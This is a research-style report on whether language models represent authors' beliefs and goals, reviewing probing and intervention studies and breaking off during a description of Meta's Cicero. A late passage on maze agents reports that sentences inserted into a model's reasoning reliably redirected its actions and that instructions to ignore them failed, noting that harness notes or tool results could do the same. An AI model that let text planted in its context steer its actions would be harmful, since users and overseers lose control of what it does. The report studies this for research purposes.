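# Language models as components of agentic systems, and the limits set by robustness and grounding

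## The question and the argument behind it

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word), given the text so far. Engineers now use such models to build agentic systems, which are programs that search the web, repair software and carry out other tasks over many steps. In this report, an agent is something that forms beliefs from what it observes and chooses actions that serve its goals. The definition of a language model does not include beliefs, goals or actions, so it is not obvious what a text predictor contributes to a system that acts. In an influential paper, *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that because people with beliefs and goals wrote the text, a network that predicts their text well will come to represent some of those beliefs and goals.

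### From a predictor to a system that acts

Formally the model is a conditional distribution

$$p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the next token and everything before it is the context. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Poems, proofs and shell commands all come out of that same repetition. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design that passes the context through a fixed stack of layers to reach each prediction.

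Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict how a document, such as a book, continues from its opening, according to a February 2026 post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Developers do this with an enormous amount of text. The data contain little besides the words, with no record of what the author could see, wanted or did afterwards.

After pre-training, a network continues documents, and it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training makes it useful. Developers set up a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant", and the model completes the Assistant's turns. Post-training then promotes knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones, according to Anthropic's *persona selection model*. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a person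 or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check has produced models that write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is ordinary output, and it helps because it is part of the context by the time the model produces the answer.

A language model only outputs text. As *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes engineers' usage, the model becomes an agent when some of that text names an action (a "tool") in a prescribed format and a program carries out the action. Willison's common short definition is that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The program that runs the loop is called the harness, though the word is also commonly used for every part of the system except the model.

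Suppose a user asks such a system to repair a failing software test. The harness assembles a context from the user's request, the list of available tools and any stored notes. The model then outputs a command to open a file. The harness checks that the command is permitted, runs it, appends the file's contents to the context and calls the model again. These steps repeat until the model's output indicates that the job is done or the harness stops the run. *Phronix* (2026) stresses that the model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into a prompt of limited length. If the system is still trying to repair that test at step forty, it is because some text in the context still describes the task.

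So the model's role is to turn text describing a situation and a goal into text that serves the goal. Andreas offers an argument for why training on documents should give a network this ability.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The argument borrows its account of agency from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) illustrates the engineering version with an air-traffic system that was then being tested at Sydney airport. The system sequences arriving aircraft and issues directives to pilots while the wind changes. Its beliefs are its information about the likely state of its environment, which it must update after each observation. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway.

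Rao and Georgeff argue that a system needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires because the world can change while the system is computing its best action. A system that recomputes that action from its beliefs and desires at every step may finish too late, while one that carries every plan to its end will sometimes follow a plan that no longer makes sense. To avoid both problems, the system can store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only after a significant change. Bratman reasons similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). He holds that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because an intention includes a commitment to act that the person tends to keep without reconsidering it.

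Andreas uses a simpler version, in which the world is in one of a set of states. A belief $B$ is, for instance, a probability distribution over those states, and a desire $D$ is a weighting or ordering of possible future states. The agent uses both to form an intention $I$ about how to behave. Some intentions are communicative, meaning they represent information that will lead other people to act in ways that serve the speaker's desires once it reaches them. A neural network has no parts explicitly labelled as beliefs or desires, so he also offers a test based on information. A belief is a part of the agent's internal state that shares a lot of information with its past observations. A desire is independent of those observations but shares a lot of information with the agent's actions.

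Text then arises in three steps:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

The population supplies someone with certain beliefs and desires, an intention follows from them, and an utterance $U$ follows from the intention. A woman who believes that the bridge is closed, and wants her friend to arrive on time, intends to warn him and writes "take the tunnel". Only the last of these reaches the training data. What the model approximates is the distribution of utterances with everything behind them summed out:

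$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(U \mid I)\, p(I \mid B, D)\, p(B, D).$$

It may look as though the sum discards the authors. But prediction from a context brings them back, as a standard identity (not one that Andreas writes out) makes plain. If $u_{<i}$ is the text so far, then

$$p(u_i \mid u_{<i}) = \sum_I p(u_i \mid u_{<i}, I)\, p(I \mid u_{<i}),$$

and the last factor is an inference from the text to the intention of whoever wrote it. A network need not calculate this sum term by term. Its predictions can only be right, though, if they vary with the evidence about the author as the sum does. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Grammar and common knowledge do not get a predictor much further. A plausible continuation depends on what else a person who believes in sentient rutabagas is likely to believe, and few such people wrote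 any of the training data.

He admits that the three-step story is a simplification. People also write out of emotion or with no particular intention, and automated processes produce some of the text. His version also differs from Bratman's because, in the equations, an intention produces one utterance and then has no further role. The air-traffic system needed intentions because they persist, and a harness that has to hold a model to a plan over hundreds of steps needs them for the same reason.

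From this picture Andreas draws two claims:

- **C1.** While predicting the next word, current language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent that produced the context, and of other agents mentioned in it.
- **C2.** Once inferred, these representations causally affect the model's predictions, so that they stand to the generated text as an agent's inner state stands to what the agent says.

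C1 could be true of a representation that has no effect on the output. C2 rules that out, and it can be tested by changing the representation and seeing whether the text changes accordingly. A sample that Andreas took from a version of GPT-3 illustrates what both claims are about, because the text keeps a character's beliefs separate from the facts. It concerns a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber, where they fall at the same rate. When the text described the character, Pat, as a physicist, Pat predicted this correctly. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the model's continuation added that this was incorrect.

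He concludes that language models can serve as building blocks for systems that communicate and act intentionally. Pre-training would already have given the model an approximate map from inner states to text, so an engineer who wants goal-directed language would only have to translate the system's goal into whatever internal code the model uses for intentions.

Andreas does not claim that language models are human-like in any general sense. Where they simulate goal-directed behaviour, he grants them beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's mapping software or motion planner has them. He also denies that the model as a whole is an agent. People who disagree with each other wrote the corpus, so there is no reason to expect the whole network to hold a belief about any given proposition. The beliefs belong to the particular agents that the network is modelling in a particular context.

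Post-training complicates this last denial. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reads Andreas as saying that a prompt conditions the model on a particular agent. Anthropic, which credits him among others, describes today's assistants in a similar way: the user is talking to a character, the Assistant, whose responses post-training has adjusted. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) agrees that there are many possible characters but finds that the Assistant stands out among them, both in the model's internal representations and in its behaviour. It also finds that post-trained models can recognise text they wrote themselves, while pre-trained models cannot. The models engineers now build with therefore have a default author, which the networks in Andreas's experiments did not have.

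### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas's own demonstration of C1 and C2 is deliberately small. It uses an imaginary encyclopedia whose articles are lists of propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe the propositions in a set $\mathcal{A}$, B-type authors believe those in a different set $\mathcal{B}$, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, each article has a single author, and authors write only what they believe. Articles by A-type and B-type authors are therefore internally consistent, although the encyclopedia as a whole constantly contradicts itself.

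Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them to predict the next token. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads one token at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each token to the next. The data included markers for where each article began and ended, but not the author's identity or type.

When he sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. The network had reproduced the mix of author types rather than averaging them. The slight surplus of O-type articles might be due to chance or to occasional slips, since one stray proposition from $\mathcal{B}$ turns an A-type article into one that only an O-type author could have written.

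He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal numbers, on the hidden state at the fifth token. The probe classified the author's type with 98% accuracy on articles held out from training.

Andreas does not say how close 98% is to the best possible score, but Bayes' rule gives that score under some assumptions. This report assumes that $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ share no propositions and are equal in size, that authors draw propositions uniformly and with replacement, and that the fifth token completes the fifth proposition. Neither these assumptions nor the arithmetic comes from Andreas's paper.

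An O-type author then picks from $\mathcal{A}$ half the time, so the chance that all five propositions come from $\mathcal{A}$ is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. An A-type author produces such a run every time. The three types are equally common, so after five propositions from $\mathcal{A}$ the probability of an A-type author is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/32} = \frac{32}{33} \approx 97\%,$$

and an ideal reader answers "A". After five from $\mathcal{B}$ the reader answers "B", and after any mixture "O", which is then certain. This reader is right about every A-type and B-type author. With O-type authors the reader goes wrong only when all five propositions happen to come from one set, which has probability $2/32 = 1/16$. Overall accuracy is

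$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{15}{16} \approx 97.9\%.$$

So a network that has extracted everything the first five propositions reveal about their author should score about 98%. If the start marker counts as one of the five tokens, only four propositions remain and the ceiling drops to 95.8%. Overlap between the two sets would also lower the ceiling, while drawing without replacement would raise it a little.

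That is the evidence for C1. For C2, Andreas intervened by setting the network's initial hidden state to the average of its states on A-type articles and letting it write. The output was A-type 89% of the time and O-type otherwise. This number has no equally precise target, but even a perfect predictor would not reach 100%. After $k$ propositions from $\mathcal{A}$ and none from $\mathcal{B}$, the probability of an O-type author is still $1/(2^k+1)$, which is one in three after a single proposition and one in nine after three. A state averaged over A-type articles could well retain some of that uncertainty.

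The network as a whole has no beliefs about this toy world, since the articles it generates contradict one another. With the right hidden state, however, it writes like someone who has beliefs about that world.

Other work suggests that the principle applies beyond this example, at least where the hidden source of the data has a clean structure. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treated a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt as the same kind of inference, which arises when the training data mix many hidden sources. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on data from processes with hidden states. They found that the networks' internal activations linearly encode the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states, and that this encoding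 carries information about the whole future of the sequence, not just the next token. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers carried out exact Bayesian inference on tasks where the right answer is computable. The paper limits its claim to eliminating hypotheses and tracking hidden states one step at a time.

"Belief" has a second meaning in this literature. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far that is sufficient for predicting what follows. This summary represents the predictor's uncertainty about its source, whereas Andreas is interested in the author's beliefs. The two coincide in the encyclopedia because the hidden source is a set of beliefs, but a network trained on data from a weather station could track the hidden state of the weather perfectly without representing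 anyone's opinion of it.

The writers in the training data must also have something in common before a network can represent it as a trait. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, showed this with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). In one dataset, two simulated writers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and two others at most 20% of the time. In another, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers trained small transformers on each dataset, then trained a linear probe on half the operators to predict whether the network's next answer would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe worked for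 the first dataset, where the truthful writers formed a group, but did markedly less well for the second, where they did not.

The same researchers also worked with real text, predicting from a question alone whether Alpaca, an instruction-following model, would answer truthfully. Their best F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) was about 65%, which is better than guessing but well below 98%. Real authors are more varied than the toy setting's three types, and they don't list propositions at random. Outside that setting, Andreas's case for C1 and C2 rests on studies of product reviews, text adventures and trivia questions.

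### What Andreas thought was missing

He never claimed that the models of 2022 were adequate components. He traced their errors to three limits.

One problem is that the training data do not record what authors believe or want. The network has to infer these hidden variables from the text, and decades of work on learning grammars from raw text had shown that such learning often finds the wrong ones. In grammar learning, tens of annotations greatly improved the results, so he suggested labelling a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals, or at least with the circumstances of writing.

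Another is the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. In 2022 it held a few thousand tokens, too few for a person's full set of beliefs, desires and intentions, and every example in his paper involves only a small part of such a set. Windows have become much longer since, but he also wanted models that separate short-term from long-term context, which a longer window does not do by itself.

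The last concerns computation. C2 requires the network to work out which utterance will serve a goal, given some beliefs. Planning algorithms do this by search, trying branches for as long as necessary. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, which in general is not enough to approximate an open-ended search. Andreas recognized that letting the model write its intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" could help, but that these steps would leave less room in the context for describing the agent whose reasoning the model is supposed to simulate. Current models use the same remedy on a very large scale when they write reasoning text.

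He also listed functions that the models of the time did not perform, including forming new long-term memories, solving planning problems, and reasoning about continuous perception and control. Engineers have since built much of that work into the harness, so we can no longer judge whether the building-block idea succeeds by evaluating the model alone.

Discussions of "AI agents" tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether the representation exists, meaning whether a network's internal numbers encode it and whether changing them changes the text. The encyclopedia experiment answers this for one toy network. The second is whether the rest of a system can use the representation. It might be hard to set to a chosen goal, fade over a long run, or give a planner nothing reliable to work with, and critics add that a model of what people write need not be a model of what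 actions do. The third is whether the assembled system works dependably and means what it says. The objection here is that a network trained on text alone has no connection to the things its words are about. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Andreas's LSTM represented its authors very well, for example, but that does not make it suitable for landing an aircraft.

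## How beliefs and goals are represented inside a language model

The encyclopedia experiment supported both of Andreas's claims in a toy network. Researchers use a probe to test whether a representation exists (C1). To test whether it affects the text (C2), they use an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network's input or internal state. In the much larger models that engineers build with, the two tests can give different results.

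### What each test can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of something described in a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. To train one, researchers run the model on many texts for which they already know the property, such as whether a beaker is full or empty. They record the activations at a chosen layer and token and fit the classifier to them. If the probe also does well on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property.

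Even if a classifier can extract a piece of information from a network's activations, later layers may not use it. The classifier may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, the moves of a chess game determine where every piece stands, so a large enough classifier could reconstruct the board from a list of moves without a language model. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, but they miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

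Interventions directly test whether a model uses a representation. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check the output. In steering, they add a fixed vector (a "direction") associated with the behaviour they want to the activations. They can also edit the input text. Almost any damage to a network will change its output, so in a good experiment researchers predict the new output and compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may carry the same information in several places, in which case changing one copy has no effect.

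### The evidence in 2022

Outside the toy setting, Andreas relied on three earlier experiments. In the oldest, published in 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. These reviews contradict one another much as the encyclopedia's articles do. One of the 4,096 numbers in the network's hidden state tracked sentiment, and it predicted whether a review's rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed this "sentiment neuron" at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote reviews with the matching attitude. The neuron therefore passed both tests, but the generated reviews contained serious grammatical errors, and a good or bad opinion of a product is among the simplest intentions a writer can have.

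For beliefs, Andreas cited a 2021 study he wrote with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye. They gave two early transformers, BART and T5, text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. Linear probes recovered the states of objects in the text with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. In the text adventures, the probes could also distinguish facts the text had left open from those it had ruled out. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a beaker as empty or full, the models continued the text accordingly, and never wrote an instruction to pour out a beaker that had been edited to be empty. Other studies from those years found that models had trouble with negation, and with working out what a phrase referred to when the text contained distractions.

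The evidence on goals came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When Stephanie Lin and colleagues used a prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, the share rose to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. Neither prompt contained facts relevant to the test questions, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed, and a description of the author's aims affected whether they used it in their answers.

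Andreas counts this as evidence for both C1 and C2, but it differs in kind from the evidence of the other two experiments because the researchers changed the prompt and read the answers without examining the activations. The result is what C2 predicts, but it does not show what changed inside the model to produce the different answers. Andreas describes all three findings as representations of narrow parts of belief, desire and intention that suit particular tasks, not as general-purpose representations.

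### Tracking who believes what

None of these experiments required a network to keep one person's beliefs apart from another's. Psychologists test this ability in children with the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally misses an event that Anne sees and the child has to say what Sally believes. Language models pass some tests like this and fail others, but their scores do not show how they reach their answers. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation behind the answers, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

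The stories all follow one pattern. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what one of them believes a container holds, and an instruction to answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. In the simplest version, neither can see what the other does, so the correct answer for Bob is "beer" if the question is about the bottle and "unknown" if it is about the cup.

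A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds to it. To copy information from earlier tokens to a later one, an attention head computes a query at the later token, compares it with a key at each earlier token, and copies mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. If two tokens carry copies of the same label, a head can use the later copy to find the earlier one and fetch the information stored with it. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The later copy of the label is the pointer, the earlier copy is the address, and the information stored with the address is the payload.

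For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the computation goes as follows:

1. The model assigns an ordering label to each character, object and drink. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee the second.
2. It copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", and those of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". Each drink now has an address made up of a character and an object.
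3. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". This pair matches the address at "beer", so attention brings back the payload there, which is the label "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. The colon now has a label but still no word. A second match, the answer lookback, finds the token that carries the label "first drink" and fetches the word "beer".

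The network fetches a label and then uses it to fetch a word. This two-step process makes sense because, as Prakash and colleagues point out, a language model processes the story before it reaches the question. It cannot prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can label information that might matter later.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on an original story and a paired one, then copied the activations at the final colon from the paired run into the original run. Suppose the question is about Carla and her cup, and the right answer in the original story is "coffee", the second drink. In the paired story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink.

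If the colon already carries the finished answer, the swap should change the output to "tea". If it carries only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink of the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions. Swaps at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. Damage to the network or crude copying of words would not easily explain "beer", so this result is much better evidence than a mere change of answer.

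In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels on the characters and objects. If the model builds both the address and the pointer from these labels, the swap should change both copies in the same way, so that they still match and the answer stays the same. As predicted, the swap had little effect. When the researchers also held the activations at the drink tokens fixed, the address kept its old value while the pointer changed, and the answer flipped to the other drink. This effect appeared for swaps between layers 20 and 34.

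In more realistic stories, the text states who can see whom. With the added sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", Bob should also believe that the cup contains coffee. In these stories the researchers found a third step, the visibility lookback. The model attaches a label to the visibility sentence, and later tokens use a copy of that label to fetch information about the person Bob can see. Changing the visibility sentence's activations from "cannot observe" to "can observe" changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Changing the activations at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to change both places at once, which would be expected if one holds an address and the other a pointer. The team suspects that the lookback fetches the observed character's ordering label, but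 stories with two characters cannot confirm or rule this out.

This is far more detailed evidence for C2 than Andreas had in 2022. The model contains information about what a character believes, and the researchers could predict how altering that information would change the model's answer. However, they used only stories that the model already answers correctly, so the results explain only its successes. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets about 95% of the simple stories right and 92% of those with visibility sentences. The 8-billion-parameter model of the same generation gets 35% and 9%, and may well process the stories differently.

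The stories are also very simple. When no character can see another, the model can answer every question by tracking who filled which container, which may have little to do with belief. The visibility sentences make the task harder, but characters in a story like Bob and Carla's can only lack beliefs, not hold false ones. The researchers repeated some of the swaps on BigToM, a separate set of stories that includes false beliefs, and found similar steps at similar layers, though they describe that evidence as preliminary.

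For most of the computation, the model represents Bob's belief as a label that means "whichever drink came first", which only has a meaning relative to one story. An engineer therefore could not use that label to give Bob a belief about a drink that the story never mentions.

### Maps, plans and a useless key

A component of an agentic system needs information about the situation it is acting in, and its output has to serve a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in mazes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out reasoning before it answers. The model receives a grid of text symbols for walls, open cells, its own position and a goal. It chooses one step up, down, left or right,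 receives the updated grid and chooses again.

The researchers tested the model on 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities. It made a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids became larger or more densely walled. The researchers then reflected, rotated, or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. These changes had no statistically significant effect on the model's performance, which suggests that its moves depend more on the task than on incidental details of the layout. This result doesn't prove that the changes had no effect, but the measured effects were small.

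An object that looked like a goal affected the model's moves. When the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, it reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had a use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Non-optimal moves were rare, at about 3% of all moves. On an open grid, up to half of the possible moves bring a walker closer to any given cell, so the 75% is best compared with roughly 50%, not zero.

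In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model took that route about two-thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at some length how keys open doors. Either way, the goal stated in the prompt was not the only influence on the model's choices.

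To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained probes on its activations just before and just after it reasoned about a move. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what that cell contained. Repeating this for every cell produced a decoded map. Before reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer classified roughly 70% of cells correctly, and about 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe classified only 39% correctly. The maps showed walls poorly and marked several neighbouring cells as the goal or the agent, but the most likely position was on average less than two steps from the true one.

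A separate decoder could also partly predict the agent's upcoming moves, up to ten at once, from the activations at three tokens. With activations from after reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% with activations from before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, although with them the decoder got only about 7% of five-move sequences entirely right. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because the agent often walks in straight lines.

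On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe decoded. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, which suggests that some errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But for every grid size, the moves fitted the real grid at least as well as the decoded map, so the probe must have missed some of the information behind them. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blur. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, though that also makes more moves count as correct.

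Their interventions were less encouraging. They took pairs of small grids that required different moves and copied activations from one run to the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. The move always changed when they copied activations at every layer at once, either at the grid itself or at the token just before the answer. This result means less than it may seem to, because replacing everything the network computed about the grid is nearly the same as giving it a different grid. The model therefore passed the test for C1, at least roughly, but there was no sign of a particular place where an engineer could edit the map to redirect the agent.

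These findings come from grids that the agent could see in full. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made the same mistakes. The researchers left partly hidden grids for later work, although an agent most needs beliefs when it has to remember or infer what it cannot see.

### The belief-action gap

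A system can have accurate information and still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They put GPT-OSS-20B in one fixed 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, and recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 runs.

They needed two estimates for each decision. For beliefs, they trained probes to predict the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together these give a probability distribution $\hat q(s)$ over the possible states $s$. For preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from choices to the values that would explain them. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the agent makes move $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ is the value of a state, they assumed that

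$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(g(T(s,a))\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(g(T(s,a'))\big)}$$

and chose $g$ to make the model's actual moves as probable as possible. The belief-action gap for a chosen move $a$ is then

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

$R$ is the value that the agent gives up by making this move instead of the best single move, judged by its own decoded beliefs and inferred preferences. In a constructed example from the paper, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so $R$ is 1.48 for an agent that moves right. If the agent could learn the true state before choosing, it could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than it expects from moving up. That difference is the value of the missing information and does not count towards $R$. $R$ is therefore zero for an agent that chooses the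 best move given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

Okcu and colleagues compared moves that the model was forced to make before any reasoning with moves it made after reasoning. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but results from probes suggest that reasoning did not give the model a clearer picture of the grid. On states not used in their training, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. They were accurate to within one step 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. Arghal and colleagues had found a similar decline, and interpreted it as a shift from describing the surroundings to selecting the next move. These probes read only three tokens, though, and the grid remained in the context throughout, so the information may have been available elsewhere.

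The fall in $R$ also depends on how well the method recovers the model's preferences. The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it. On new states, the first set predicted 29.2% of moves and the second predicted 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. They caution against comparing the two figures directly, since the moves without reasoning were much more lopsided. A value function that predicts moves better will usually also rate the chosen move higher, which makes $R$ smaller, so some of the improvement could come from a better fit and not from a better match between beliefs and actions.

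Other evidence for the gap does not depend on $R$. Three times, the agent walked into a wall, yet when the researchers separately asked the model whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes. This is a small sample, and a separate question may bring out information the model did not use when it moved.

The researchers also followed 1,276 decisions through the reasoning text, repeatedly interrupting the model to force a choice. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the text. For some of these decisions, they also had the model's descriptions of the grid, covering 682 changes of preferred move. Only 14 of those changes happened at the same moment as any of the model's answers about the grid became right or wrong. If the model were changing its choice because it had corrected a belief about the grid, the two should have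 coincided far more often.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to redirect the choice by inserting a sentence into the model's unfinished reasoning and forcing an answer. The sentence said that another look at the grid showed the model's current second choice to be the correct move. The model always followed it when it had been giving its original final choice a probability below 0.7, and still did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the sentence mattered.

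When given the grid from one decision and the reasoning from another, the model mostly followed the reasoning, even though it contradicted the grid.

One study examined activations from up to twelve tokens at the end of the model's reasoning. A probe on these activations could estimate how decided the model was, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values. The researchers also changed the activations by adding a steering direction associated with a particular move, replacing a small part of them with activations from another decision, or replacing them for the whole stretch of text.

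| Change | Cases in which the forced choice became the intended one |
|---|---|
| Inserted sentence naming a different move | 62.5% to 100% |
| Reasoning borrowed from another decision, cut near its end | 68.9% |
| Instruction to disregard the borrowed reasoning | 1.0% |
| Steering direction | 3.6% |
| Random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations | 0% |
| Replacing the activations for the whole stretch | 20.8% |

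In this setting, inserting text was a far more effective way to influence the model's choice than steering its internal representations. The comparison somewhat favours text, because the inserted sentence contains the answer and comes immediately before the forced choice, so the model had no chance to continue reasoning and perhaps notice the mistake. The researchers also chose the steering location because a probe could read how decided the model was there, not which move it favoured. They had no steering direction already known to work on this model against which to check the method. They emphasize that their result covers the layers and edits they tried, in one small deterministic world, and does not show that the model makes no use of the information.

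The failure does not occur in every model and task. In the stories about Bob and Carla, swapping activations in the larger Llama-3-70B changed the answer as predicted, in some experiments every time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and two colleagues in which editing representations of belief substantially changed how well models answered questions about other people's beliefs. The sentiment neuron was also easy to control. Model size may partly explain the difference, but the Llama experiments differed in other ways too. The model answered in one word without written reasoning, the two stories in each pair had almost the same form, and the researchers had a precise hypothesis about which label to look for and where.

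Even a reliable swap would be of limited use to an engineer. Getting the activations for "tea" required running the model on a story in which the answer was already "tea", and an engineer who has such a text can usually put it in the prompt instead. A steering direction would be more useful because it could work across many prompts without a matching text for each, but edits of this kind did no better than chance in GPT-OSS-20B.

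Inserting a sentence was the most effective way to change the model's choice in the maze, more effective than setting the internal code for intentions that Andreas had in mind. The sentence worked whether or not the move it recommended was good, and explicitly instructing the model to ignore bad reasoning had almost no effect. When a harness builds its prompts from notes, tool results and the model's earlier reasoning, any of those texts could redirect the next action.

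## Giving a language model an intention to express

In the maze experiments, inserting a sentence redirected the model far more reliably than editing its activations. But a planning program outputs moves rather than sentences, so a system built around one needs a way to make the language model's words follow from those moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented attempt, Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

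Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at the same time. An attack usually fails unless another unit supports it. That unit can belong to another player, so players need each other's help, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise.

### From the board to a message

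In one of the paper's examples, Cicero is playing France and has just offered England a truce. To choose its next move, Cicero has to estimate what England will do. A network trained on human games predicts each player's next orders from the board, the recent orders and the conversation. If England replies that it will leave the English Channel, the network assigns a high probability to that withdrawal.

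A program that relied on this prediction alone would be easy to fool. Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, therefore also considers what England stands to gain. It assumes that each player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, to maximise

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

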